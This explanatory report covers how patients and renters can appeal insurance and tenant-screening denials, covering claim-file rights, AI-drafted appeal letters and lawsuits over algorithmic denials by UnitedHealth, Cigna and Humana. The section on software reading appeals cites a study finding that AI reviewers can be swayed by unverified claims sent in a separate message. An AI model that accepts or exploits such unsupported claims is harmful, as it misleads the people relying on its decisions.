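Reviewers often miss a mistake when they have to find it themselves, so a person challenging a decision should show them where it is. To do this, the person needs to identify the rule the insurer or landlord applied and the fact or judgement that settled the case under it, then send evidence on that point.

An appeal can easily address the wrong point. *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, an article on getting costly bowel-disease drugs covered, describes cases where the insurer seems to refuse a drug but is refusing only the place where the patient would receive it. A letter about how well the drug works won't help then. The patient needs to accept the insurer's preferred clinic or explain why she can't use it.

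Many patients prepare a medical argument when the dispute isn't medical. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a June 2026 survey report from the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, cites a study in which medical necessity accounted for only 5% of denials. Most of the others involved excluded services, administrative problems, a missing referral or approval, or a reason the insurer didn't specify.

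Correcting a fact is different from asking for judgement. A renter can use a court record to prove that a judge dismissed an eviction case. But a renter who wants a landlord to overlook a five-year-old debt has to persuade someone with authority to make an exception, because no document can prove that the landlord should.

| Ground of refusal | Evidence that answers it | What it asks for | Where to send it |
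|---|---|---|---|
| Missing record or wrong billing code | The record, or a corrected code from the doctor's office | Correction | The insurer |
| Not medically necessary | A clinician's letter that covers each criterion, with notes and test results | Judgement | The insurer, then the independent reviewer |
| Experimental treatment | Guidelines and studies of similar patients | Judgement | The insurer, then the independent reviewer |
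| Cheaper treatment not yet tried | Dates, doses and results of earlier treatments, or the reason one would be unsafe | Both | The insurer, then the independent reviewer |
| Policy exclusion | The policy's wording, and facts showing that it doesn't describe this care | Usually judgement | The insurer, then a regulator or court |
| Repair estimate too low | A contractor's list of omitted work, with photos | Both | The adjuster, then appraisal |
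| Somebody else's court record | Identity document, date of birth and past addresses | Correction | The screening company, with a copy to the landlord |
| Eviction case with no outcome | The court's record of how the case ended | Correction | The screening company, with a copy to the landlord |
| Disputed rent debt | Lease, receipts and the old landlord's account | Correction | The screening company and whoever reported the debt |
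| Low score or poor credit | Rent payments and references | Judgement | The landlord |
| Income too low | Payslips, or the voucher's terms | Both | The landlord |
| Accurate criminal or eviction record | Its age, the circumstances and what has changed | Judgement | The landlord, or the reviewer in subsidised housing |
| Problem caused by a disability | A clinician's letter explaining the connection | Judgement | The landlord, as an accommodation request |

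### Getting the insurer's file

For private employers' plans, the main rule on disclosure is 29 CFR 2560.503-1 (eCFR, *Claims procedure*). In the denial letter, the insurer must give its specific reasons, cite the plan terms behind them and describe any further material the patient needs to supply. If it relied on an internal guideline, it must include the guideline or offer a free copy. For a medical-necessity denial, it must also explain how it applied its clinical judgement to the patient, or offer to do so. An insurer can comply just by making these offers, so the patient should accept them in writing.

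The patient can also get free copies of everything "relevant" to the claim. Under the rule, this includes anything submitted, considered or generated while making the decision, whether or not the insurer relied on it. It also includes the plan's policy statements about the treatment for that diagnosis, and records showing that the plan followed its own safeguards for deciding similar claims consistently. The plan must identify any medical expert it consulted about the denial, even if it didn't follow the expert's advice.

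If Ruth has an employer plan, her 14-day forecast seems to qualify, since the insurer's software generated it while the insurer was deciding her claim. The insurer might argue that the program's inner workings don't qualify, and the rule doesn't mention software. Ruth should therefore ask specifically for any score, forecast or software report about her, along with the reviewer's notes and the guideline.

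According to the Commonwealth Fund, the Affordable Care Act extended the denial rules for employer plans to most marketplace and individual policies. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* offers a free tool that writes a request for the claim file, which can include internal correspondence, case notes and recordings of phone calls. Some patients told ProPublica they had learned from the notes that their denial was due to a cost-cutting programme. Others got a denial reversed after obtaining recordings of calls in which company staff introduced errors into their case.

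Patients and lawyers interviewed for *Health Insurance Claim Denied?* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2023) found it useful to request their claim file before appealing. ProPublica expects an insurer to supply it within 30 days. A patient with 180 days to appeal has time to wait for the file, but Ruth doesn't if her cover ends tomorrow. She should send her therapist's notes and request the file immediately.

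### A letter that answers the criteria

The insurer's criteria make a good outline for the clinician's letter. Under each criterion, the clinician gives the relevant finding, its date and the page of the records that contains it.

Suppose Ruth's insurer applied a guideline under which therapy can continue at home once the patient can manage safely with the help available there. Her therapist might write either of these paragraphs, both invented:

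> *Weak:* Ruth has been through a terrible ordeal and is working very hard. In my professional opinion she needs more rehabilitation, and sending her home now would be wrong. I have treated hip fractures for 20 years and strongly urge you to reconsider.

A strong appeal might read, "Your letter of 3 March states that Ruth can safely continue therapy at home. On 2 March she walked 15 feet with one person holding her, up from 5 feet on 20 February. She can't yet climb a step, and there are three at her front door. She lives alone, so nobody could help her to the bathroom at night. A home therapist would see her for three hours a week. With daily therapy here, I expect her to climb three steps using a rail by 13 March, and I will test this every three days. I attach my notes for 18 February to 2 March."

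The therapist may be right in the first version, but a reviewer can reject it in one sentence because it contains no finding to dispute. To reject the second, the reviewer would have to explain how a woman who can't climb a step would get into her house. The second version also gives the aim of the treatment and a date for checking progress, so the reviewer has less reason to suspect that the stay will go on indefinitely.

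The full letter should cover any other criteria in the same way, cite a published guideline on hip fracture recovery, and explain how the guideline applies to Ruth. It should also address evidence that seems to weaken her case. If a nurse once recorded that Ruth walked 40 feet, the reviewer will probably find that note, so the therapist should explain what help Ruth had that day.

The letter can include a request for a reviewer in a named specialty, such as rehabilitation medicine. An employer plan must consult a professional on appeal, but that person won't necessarily have the requested specialty. Ruth can ask who the plan consulted and point out a poor match. If a doctor who knows her condition determines that the case is urgent under the rule, the plan must treat it as urgent.

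A plan that pays disability benefits must explain why it disagrees with the professionals who treated the claimant. The rule doesn't require this for health claims, so the therapist should ask the reviewer to identify any finding they reject and explain why. The insurer can ignore the request, but doing so would strengthen Ruth's argument under *Nord*.

### Building the record before a lawsuit

In an ERISA lawsuit, the judge generally considers only the evidence the insurer had when it decided, because the legal question is often whether the insurer's decision was reasonable given that evidence. If Ruth's family sends the therapist's notes after the insurer has refused her final appeal, the judge might decline to consider them, even if the judge thinks they prove her case.

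Ruth should include material she might otherwise save for a lawyer, such as a photograph of her front steps, the guideline her therapist cites, and any argument that the insurer's guideline conflicts with the plan.

Ruth also needs a dated list of every page she sent, with proof of delivery. Wanda Glenn won partly because MetLife hadn't given its own experts all of her doctors' reports. Ruth can make that argument only if she can show that the insurer had the notes.

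### What a renter can send

A renter usually needs to send two sets of documents, one to the screening company, which can correct a record, and one to the landlord, who can decide to overlook it.

A rental applicant who has been matched to someone else's record can send an identity document and a list of past addresses, and point out any detail in the court file that doesn't match their own. To show how their own eviction case ended, an applicant needs the court's record of the outcome, called the "disposition". A certified copy is the strongest evidence, but a printout from the court's website is quicker to get.

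Rent debts are often inflated or inaccurate, according to NCLC, so they need a closer look. Suppose a former landlord reports a debt of $2,400 but never credited the tenant's $1,500 deposit. Her lease, the deposit receipt and the landlord's account of charges and payments would support reducing the debt to $900. The new landlord would still have to decide how much weight to give the remaining $900, and a repayment agreement might help.

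A record of late payment can also be accurate but misleading. NCLC notes that tenants who exercise a right to withhold rent over poor conditions may appear to have missed payments. A tenant can use a housing inspector's report and her letters to the landlord to explain why she withheld rent.

When a rental applicant is rejected because of a low score, the best evidence for an appeal is probably a record of rent paid. The National Consumer Law Center argues that credit scores aren't designed to measure whether someone will pay rent. Two years of bank statements show whether the applicant has paid it in the past, and a previous landlord's reference can add that they looked after the flat.

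A voucher holder should show how much of the rent the housing agency pays and how much the tenant pays. A landlord who requires an income of three times the rent would require $6,000 a month for a $2,000 flat. If the agency pays $1,380, as in the example based on Mary Louis's voucher, the tenant owes $620, and three times that share is an income of only $1,860 a month. A letter from the agency can confirm both payments. Where state or local law protects voucher holders, the renter can cite it too.

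A disability letter should explain how the condition caused the problem in the report and why the requested exception would help, but it usually doesn't need to name the diagnosis. For an old conviction or eviction, evidence of changed circumstances might include a new job, a completed treatment programme or several years without another case.

The renter shouldn't assume that the landlord has seen the entry she is explaining, since the landlord may have received only a score or a recommendation. A short covering note with the relevant page attached is best. Tessa could write:

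> Your report lists an eviction case against me. The judge dismissed it on 6 May 2024, and I attach the court's record. I also attach bank statements showing 24 months of rent paid on time since then. Please reconsider my application. I can sign the lease this week.

The bank statements matter because, as So's experiment suggests, proof of the dismissal may not be enough to change a landlord's mind.

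### Which appeals succeed

The most detailed evidence on what persuades independent reviewers concerns proton therapy, an expensive radiotherapy that can spare healthy tissue. *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy* (Brooks, Sio and colleagues, 2025) examines published external reviews from California, New York and Washington. It reports an average success rate of 42.1%, but the counts in its table (251 reversals in 654 cases) give 38%.

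Success depended heavily on the illness. Reviewers reversed 11 of 13 denials for sarcoma, 71 of 138 for breast cancer and 22 of 133 for prostate cancer. In New York, they reversed 44% of proton therapy denials and 73% of denials for other radiation treatments. Even a well-written letter from a doctor can't change the strength of the research on a treatment.

Reviewers who approved proton therapy tended to cite facts specific to the patient, national guidelines, published studies, and a comparison of the radiation doses from proton therapy and ordinary treatment. Reviewers who refused it often noted that this evidence was missing or inconclusive. Brooks and colleagues recommend including all four kinds of evidence, which fits the principle of answering each criterion.

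But the researchers didn't test different letters on the same cases. A reviewer who has decided to approve a treatment will naturally mention the evidence for it, and doctors with stronger cases can write stronger letters. Some of the researchers also work at centres that provide proton therapy, though they declare no competing financial interests.

The choice of reviewer mattered too. In New York, the review organisation Acentra reversed 27% of 137 denials, while IPRO reversed 59% of 91 and MCMC 59% of 68. Unless Acentra received much weaker cases, the same appeal could have been about twice as likely to succeed at IPRO or MCMC. Some reviewers also upheld denials on the ground that the plan had used "sound medical judgment", although they were supposed to consider the question afresh.

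*Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee* found that medical evidence and cost both affected whether an insurer's committee approved drugs that weren't on its standard list. The committee approved 282 of 335 requests. Stronger evidence multiplied the odds of approval by about 41, though the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 237. An available alternative cut the odds to about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been, and a cost above the committee's limit cut them to about a hundredth. Patients can't do much about the price, but their doctors can explain why the alternative won't work.

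Patients report less success than insurers do. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 30% of people who challenged a prior authorization denial said the insurer approved the care, a quarter said it approved a different kind of care, and a third said it still refused. The survey covered working-age adults with private insurance, including employer plans, and some of the challenges they described may not have been formal appeals.

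About half of the people with a denial hadn't challenged it. Many thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had a right to one, or didn't know whom to contact.

### Help from advocates

A patient can have someone else handle the appeal. An employer plan must accept an authorised representative, though it can set reasonable procedures for checking that the person is authorised. Brooks and colleagues advise getting the authorisation form signed at the first appeal so that it doesn't delay a later one. In an urgent case, a health professional who knows the patient's condition can act as the representative.

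The doctor's office is often the best place to start gathering evidence, since it holds the records. Kujan writes for the American College of Rheumatology that some practices have care coordinators who can supply documents and contacts. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups spent months disputing a bill for his wife's genetic cancer test and got a different answer from each person he asked. The insurer agreed to pay part of the bill after her oncologist sent more information.

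Professional claims staff may recover a lot of money. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports that insurers eventually reversed between 46% and 73% of denials, depending on the type of insurance and service. These appear to be shares of all denied claims, including those nobody appealed. Many were probably billing problems that staff could correct and resubmit, so the figures can't predict the result of a dispute over medical necessity.

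Public consumer assistance programmes help patients in 31 states and Washington, D.C. The Commonwealth Fund reports that they recovered more than $18 million in the first year of federal grants, which have since ended, and that Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021. The totals don't show how much the same patients would have recovered without help.

For renters, the only evidence comes from individual cases, such as Monica Douglas's successful appeal with help from a local housing group. Nobody seems to have measured how often renters get a decision re-examined with or without an advocate.

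### Software that drafts appeals

Patients can also use AI to draft the appeal. A typical tool identifies the reason for the denial from the denial letter, the policy and the medical records. It then searches for policy terms, guidelines and studies that counter that reason, and drafts a letter for the patient or doctor to check. Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) describes a tool from Counterforce Health that searches the patient's policy for the best argument.

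Past appeal decisions are another useful source. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned a denial based on this rule, the software can reuse the regulator's wording. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) used public decisions from New York and California to train models that predict whether an external appeal will succeed.

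Gartner's models can also classify a description as too vague to support a prediction. "My hospital stay was denied" could describe a strong case or a weak one. A more specific description can be more useful. In California's state-regulated commercial plans, for instance, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials for Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. Patients can search the same public databases for similar cases without using AI.

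#### Reported success

Warris Bokhari, the founder of Claimable, says in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* that the company has a 75% success rate. Claimable charges about $40 to $50 per appeal. GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reports a success rate of more than 50% for Counterforce's free tool, compared with 40% for appeals generally. Both sets of figures come from the companies.

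Neither figure shows that the software improved anyone's chances. Potter (2026), in *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, summarises a Bloomberg analysis in which patients who appealed prior authorization denials at five large insurers won about half the time overall, and up to 90% of the time in some plans. A tool's success rate can therefore depend heavily on which cases it handles. Suppose it handles 60 appeals of a kind that normally succeeds 90% of the time and 40 of a kind that succeeds half the time. It would win 74 of the 100 even if its letters were no better than anyone else's.

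Claimable's figure could reflect this kind of selection, since the company handled appeals for only 28 conditions and 90 treatments in April 2026, and its customers have cared enough to pay for help.

Claimable sometimes sends the letters it writes to executives, politicians and journalists as well as the appeals department, according to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). In *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top*, Potter describes Donald Grant, who sent an 11-page legal and medical appeal to UnitedHealth's chief executive after the company refused his surgery. The company then approved the surgery, but one case can't show whether the appeal's contents or its recipient led to the approval.

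A fair test would give a randomly chosen half of the patients an AI-drafted letter and the rest their usual help, then compare how many denials insurers reversed for each group.

#### What the letters contain

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write these letters. Each model wrote one letter for each of 45 invented cases from five medical specialties, and the resulting 135 letters were scored on criteria such as clinical accuracy and a clear case for the treatment. All three models averaged more than 97% of the available points. Newer models have since replaced them.

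The letters were weaker on practical details. Only 45 of the 135 included a billing code, 19 included the place of treatment and 12 included a specific period for the requested approval. A doctor's office can easily add these details, which an insurer may need to process the request. The study scored the letters' quality but didn't send them to insurers, so it can't show whether better letters win more approvals.

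Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts, but they had given the models every relevant fact and checked only five letters in detail by hand. Incomplete patient records give the software more gaps to fill. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Claimable tries to prevent invented facts by restricting its software to selected studies, laws, policies and past appeals. Counterforce's co-founder told CityView that its software never invents information, and the company makes the software cite its sources so that users can check them.

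One invented study in an appeal letter gives the insurer a reason to distrust the rest of it, so the patient or doctor should open every source and confirm that it covers the same treatment and a similar patient. They should also compare any quoted policy term with the policy. The clinician has to confirm every medical fact before signing.

#### Privacy

The medical records that make a letter persuasive are also sensitive. HIPAA protects them when an insurer or doctor holds them, but KFF points out that the law doesn't cover technology companies that receive a patient's records. Before uploading any records, the patient should check whether the company keeps them, sells them or uses them to train AI. She can remove her name, address and membership number from the copies and add those details to the finished letter herself.

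### When software reads the appeal

Insurers, doctors and patients all use AI in the claims process, so one program may respond to text that another wrote. This could favour confident writing over evidence. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of customer requests can favour unverified claims sent in a separate message. If insurers' programs have the same weakness, some unsupported appeals will succeed until insurers notice and demand more proof. An honest patient is safer attaching supporting records from the start.

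Cheap appeals could also make bulk denials less profitable. Cigna expected 5% of PxDx denials to be appealed, which would mean 890 appeals from the 17,800 denials it predicted each year for the nerve test. If free software raised the appeal rate to 50%, there would be 8,900. At an assumed cost of $100 each, handling those 8,900 appeals would use up $890,000 of the $2.4 million that Cigna expected to save, not counting payments for any claims it had wrongly denied.

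Insurers might respond by using software to sort and summarise the appeals. An employer plan would still have to consult a health professional on medical questions. But if appeals rose tenfold and the insurer hired no more professionals, each would have a tenth of the time for each file.

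## Proving that no real review took place

A patient can't tell from a denial letter whether the doctor who signed it opened her file. Most of the evidence is in the insurer's records, and getting them usually takes a lawsuit or a regulator. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana over their software, but none of those cases appears to have gone to trial yet.

### Signs of a nominal review

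A review is nominal when a person signs the decision without really considering the case.

| Sign | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time per case | Logs of when the reviewer opened and closed each file | The reviewer read the files earlier and signed them together |
| Few departures from the software | The software's output beside each final decision | The software was usually right |
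| A screen without the evidence | Screenshots and access settings | The reviewer opened the records in another program |
| Wrong credentials | Each reviewer's licence and specialty | The question didn't need a specialist |
| Training that treats the output as the answer | Slides, scripts and manuals | Trainers also taught staff when to depart from it |
| Targets or discipline for departures | Scorecards, bonus rules and warnings | The insurer penalised bad reasons, not departures |
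| More denials after adoption | Monthly denial rates for each type of care | Something else changed at the same time |

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a reviewer didn't have time to review each case. Cheryl Dopke, the Cigna medical director, signed 121,000 denials in two months. At two minutes each, they would have taken her about 4,000 hours, or 100 forty-hour weeks. To make this check, an advocate needs only the number of denials and the number of people who signed them. In less extreme cases the logs matter more, because a doctor who reads 30 files in the morning and signs them all after lunch will seem, from the signing times alone, to have spent a few seconds on each.

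A low departure rate proves little by itself. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong, and two doctors each review the full set and reverse 20. The first doctor's reversals all correct mistakes, but the second doctor picks hers at random, so only about two do. Both depart from the software 2% of the time, and independent clinicians would have to reread a sample of the files to tell them apart. When software predicts a discharge date, as nH Predict does, an advocate can also count the days between that date and the date cover ended. If cover nearly always ends within a day of the prediction, although patients recover at very different speeds, the insurer needs to explain why.

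The strongest evidence is often which records the reviewer could open, because a reviewer can't consider a record they can't see. The program's settings were enough to show that Mikhail Arroyo's building manager couldn't have reviewed his criminal record. Credentials and training are weaker evidence because, although an unqualified reviewer is a clear sign of a bad review, a well-trained specialist can still sign a decision without reading the file.

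A rise in one insurer's denial rate is more informative when compared with another insurer's over the same period. In the Senate subcommittee's figures, UnitedHealthcare's nursing-home denial rate rose by 11.2 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, while CVS's rose by 0.9. Industry-wide changes probably don't explain the difference of about ten points, but the software was only one of the things that changed at UnitedHealthcare.

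### The promise at the centre of Lokken

Gene Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that nH Predict determined when their cover ended. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven state-law claims and let two continue (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

Tunheim first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue, since none of them had finished Medicare's appeals process, as is normally required. He excused them because of two allegations, which he had to treat as true at that stage: that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that none ever became ready for court. He also found that later payment couldn't make up for the harm, because patients had to pay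 for their own care or go without it while they appealed.

Federal Medicare standards override most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, so Judge Tunheim dismissed claims such as bad faith and unfair practices, leaving only breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim did not need to apply Medicare's rules to compare that statement with what the company did. He called these matters of "basic contract principles" in a passage quoted in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

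The theory is fragile because it depends on a sentence that UnitedHealthcare chose to write, and an insurer could reword such a sentence for next year's members. Medicare's own rules require a clinician to review a medical-necessity denial, but the plaintiffs can't use this suit to enforce them. Judge Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but he confirmed in June 2025 that the claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

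### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to start with evidence about the named plaintiffs' own care and seek judgment before any further discovery. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). On 9 March 2026, she ruled on seven kinds of evidence still in dispute. The table is based on the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

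| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Nursing-home claims since January 2017, and documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
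| Purchase of naviHealth | Plans for handling post-acute claims, and projected savings on them | UnitedHealth's general revenue, profits and value |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into nH Predict, or into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
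| AI Review Board | Its oversight of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Staff who helped decide to end cover for 300 class members, and everyone who trained reviewers to use nH Predict | The staff involved in every class member's case |

Elkins refused to order disclosure of the source code because it wasn't relevant to the contract claims, not because it was a trade secret. This probably does the plaintiffs little harm, since the code would show how the program calculates a forecast, and they need to know what the doctor did with the forecast. Not getting the guidelines may hurt them more, because the guidelines might have shown that the forecasts conflicted with Medicare's criteria. But Tunheim had already removed that question from the case.

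The records on staff incentives could be the most useful, because scorecards and warnings would show whether managers enforced the goals that Ross and Herman reported.

UnitedHealth also objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth began working for its plans. Elkins replied that earlier records could show what had changed, and cited the Senate finding that post-acute denials more than doubled. That finding is weaker evidence here than it looks, because it concerns admissions, and the named plaintiffs seem to be mainly disputing stays that were cut short.

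She didn't specify how to choose the 300 class members. If they are chosen at random, the plaintiffs could question the staff involved and estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often a doctor opened the medical records. If UnitedHealth picks the cases, the sample would be much less useful.

UnitedHealth had 21 days to produce everything. It got an extension to 29 April after reviewing more than 40,000 documents and producing over 60,000 pages, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) records that UnitedHealth asked for more time again and the plaintiffs didn't object.

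### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of how it uses nH Predict in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals and can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay still qualifies, the file goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors with eight to twelve weeks of company training. UnitedHealth maintains that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

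If the files confirm this, UnitedHealth has a good defence to a claim that software replaced its doctors. However, naviHealth's medical director cited the forecast in Frances Walter's case, which is evidence against that defence. Walter had a different insurer, so she isn't part of this suit, and one case can't establish a practice.

UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though it says they make the final choice. The forecast could therefore influence when a patient's cover ends even if the doctor never looks at it. Suppose the program predicts 14 days for Ruth and her coordinator schedules a review for day 12. A doctor may then consider ending her cover that day. If the forecast had been 24 days, the same doctor might not have seen her file for another week.

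It would also complicate the plaintiffs' proof. A cluster of terminations around the predicted dates could mean that doctors deferred to the program, or only that coordinators sent them the files at about that time. To tell which, the plaintiffs could look at patients whose reviews happened well before or after the predicted date and see whether doctors still ended coverage near that date. If the program affected only the timing of reviews, UnitedHealth could still argue that a physician made each decision, as it had promised.

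### What the broken promise would be worth

The plaintiffs want class-wide damages based on a "price premium", the extra amount members paid because they expected clinicians to decide. In 2026 UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator with a different one. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS, so UnitedHealth can argue that refunding part of the premium would rewrite an approved rate.

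Suppose a member paid $50 a month for a plan that an expert says was worth $45 without real clinical review. She would claim the $5 difference, or $60 a year. UnitedHealth would argue that awarding her this money would amount to a court setting the rate at $45. The plaintiffs would answer that $50 was a fair price for the service she was promised but didn't get.

The plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), make that argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*. They cite a 2023 ruling in the same federal district, which declined to apply the doctrine to insurance practices the regulator hadn't been told about. Whether the doctrine applies here may therefore depend largely on what UnitedHealth disclosed to CMS about nH Predict. They also object that UnitedHealth had known about their theory for years and told them of the defence in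 May 2026, but didn't ask permission to add it until August.

Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September, which means only that UnitedHealth can raise it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may now be later.

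Individual members might receive very little even if the plaintiffs win completely. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, which would make an overpayment hard to measure. Dolores Millam's nursing-home bill, by comparison, was almost $40,000. The plaintiffs have also asked for compensation for the broken promises. But to award someone the cost of her care, the court might have to decide that Medicare covered it, which would raise the pre-emption issue again.

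### Cigna: a doctor who "pushes the button"

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over PxDx, its system for matching procedures to diagnoses. They rely on a similar promise. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that Cigna's policies indicated that a "medical director" would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its discretion to interpret the plans let it use the algorithm.

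Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. As quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that it was an abuse of discretion to interpret the plan as letting the algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button", because that interpretation "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". This is probably the most useful ruling so far for anyone challenging a nominal review. Judges usually defer to an ERISA plan administrator's interpretation of the plan, but Drozd held that a signature wasn't enough to satisfy this plan's terms. He was ruling on allegations, so Cigna can still try to show that its doctors did more.

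He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the terms in their own plans that entitled them to the money. Some had relied on Cigna's general coverage policy rather than their plans. According to Cigna (2025), three of the six named plaintiffs also lost their remaining claims. Cigna denies in the same filing that PxDx is an "algorithm", but that shouldn't matter much if the question is whether a doctor made the decision.

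The plaintiffs suing Cigna started with better evidence than Lokken's estate had, because ProPublica had already published Cigna's internal figures on review times. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" in a court filing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The plaintiffs' motion for class certification was due on 15 October 2026, and the last brief on it was due in February 2027 (*Minute Order*, 2026).

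### Humana: paying for a process

Humana also used nH Predict, and the estate of Joanne Barrows and other members are suing the company in Kentucky. They allege that Humana disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the program's output, and that staff refused to give patients their nH Predict reports. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed part of the case to continue in August 2025.

Jennings reached a similar result to Tunheim's on the contract claims, but for different reasons. Tunheim thought that the claims against UnitedHealth arose from denied benefits, so he needed a reason to excuse the unfinished appeals. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), Jennings found that the plaintiffs could prove their contract claims without showing that any denial was wrong, because they had allegedly paid for an individual assessment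 and got a computer's instead. The proposed class for those claims therefore includes every buyer of a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, even those who never made a claim. This theory helps the plaintiffs with the unfinished appeals, but it ties their case more closely to the price of the insurance, so Humana may well raise the filed-rate defence too if it works in Minnesota.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from successful appeals. The plaintiffs allege that patients overturn more than 90% of the denials they appeal, and treat this as proof that the program is inaccurate. In *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), Humana cites the plaintiffs' own successful appeals as proof that the appeals process works and that they should have finished it. Humana has a point about the plaintiffs who won. The 90% figure covers only the denials that people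 chose to appeal, and a reversal doesn't show whether the first doctor read the file.

### UMR: a rule that refused everyone

In 2023 the Labor Department sued UMR in Wisconsin under ERISA. UMR, a UnitedHealth company, processes claims for more than 2,000 self-insured employer plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency-room claims based only on diagnosis codes, without asking whether a sensible person with those symptoms would have thought it was an emergency. It also alleged that for about three years UMR had denied every claim for certain urine drug tests without checking whether the patient needed one. The case didn't depend on how long anyone spent reviewing a claim.

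If an administrator denies every claim of one kind even though the plan covers some of them, the pattern shows that nobody considered the individual patients. The key evidence is then the written rule and the claims data, which the department can obtain by investigating. The case ended with the settlement fund that KFF describes, so there is no trial verdict for others to cite.

The department could also act for people in thousands of plans at once, without finding a patient willing to sue or asking a judge to certify a class. This makes its case the most effective of the four for getting money to patients, though further payments by this route depend on the department choosing to bring more such cases.

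### What stands in the way

Secrecy is a problem even after a company hands over its files. In February 2026 both sides in *Lokken* asked the court to continue sealing documents from their dispute over evidence (*Joint Motion to Continue Sealing*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers can use sealed material, but other patients and researchers can't, so plaintiffs in each new case may have to gather the evidence again.

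ERISA limits what a patient can win. She can sue for the benefits she was owed and for certain court orders, but generally not for punitive damages or compensation for the injury that a wrongful denial caused. An insurer that loses may therefore owe only what it should have paid. ERISA also overrides most state-law claims that might allow her to recover more.

Delay is especially hard on patients who were old or ill when the dispute began. The February 2025 ruling lists Frank Perry, Carol Clemens and William Hull as plaintiffs. By September 2026, UnitedHealth Group was answering a complaint from their estates. Hull died on 13 February 2026, two days after a hearing about which documents the company had to produce.

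Advocacy groups outlast individual patients but can't easily sue in their place. The ruling against the Connecticut Fair Housing Center in the Arroyo case shows that spending money to oppose a practice doesn't give a group the right to sue over it. A group usually has to find affected patients and support their case.

Shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware can also demand certain internal records under state law. Investors used that law to obtain UnitedHealth documents for a suit against the company's directors. But the *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in August by a Swedish fund manager and others, is public only in a redacted version. Any money the suit recovers would go to the company, not to patients.

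### Evidence without a lawsuit

A patient with an employer plan can check the reviewer's notes in her claim file. If the notes don't mention the main fact in her records, the omission is good evidence for her appeal, but it can't show how the reviewer treated other patients.

CMS publishes each Medicare Advantage insurer's denials and appeals. These figures can reveal a sudden rise, but they don't show who reviewed the requests or for how long. The new reports in Washington and Maryland will add how often insurers used software in denials, but an insurer could still report the same numbers whether its doctors read every file or none.

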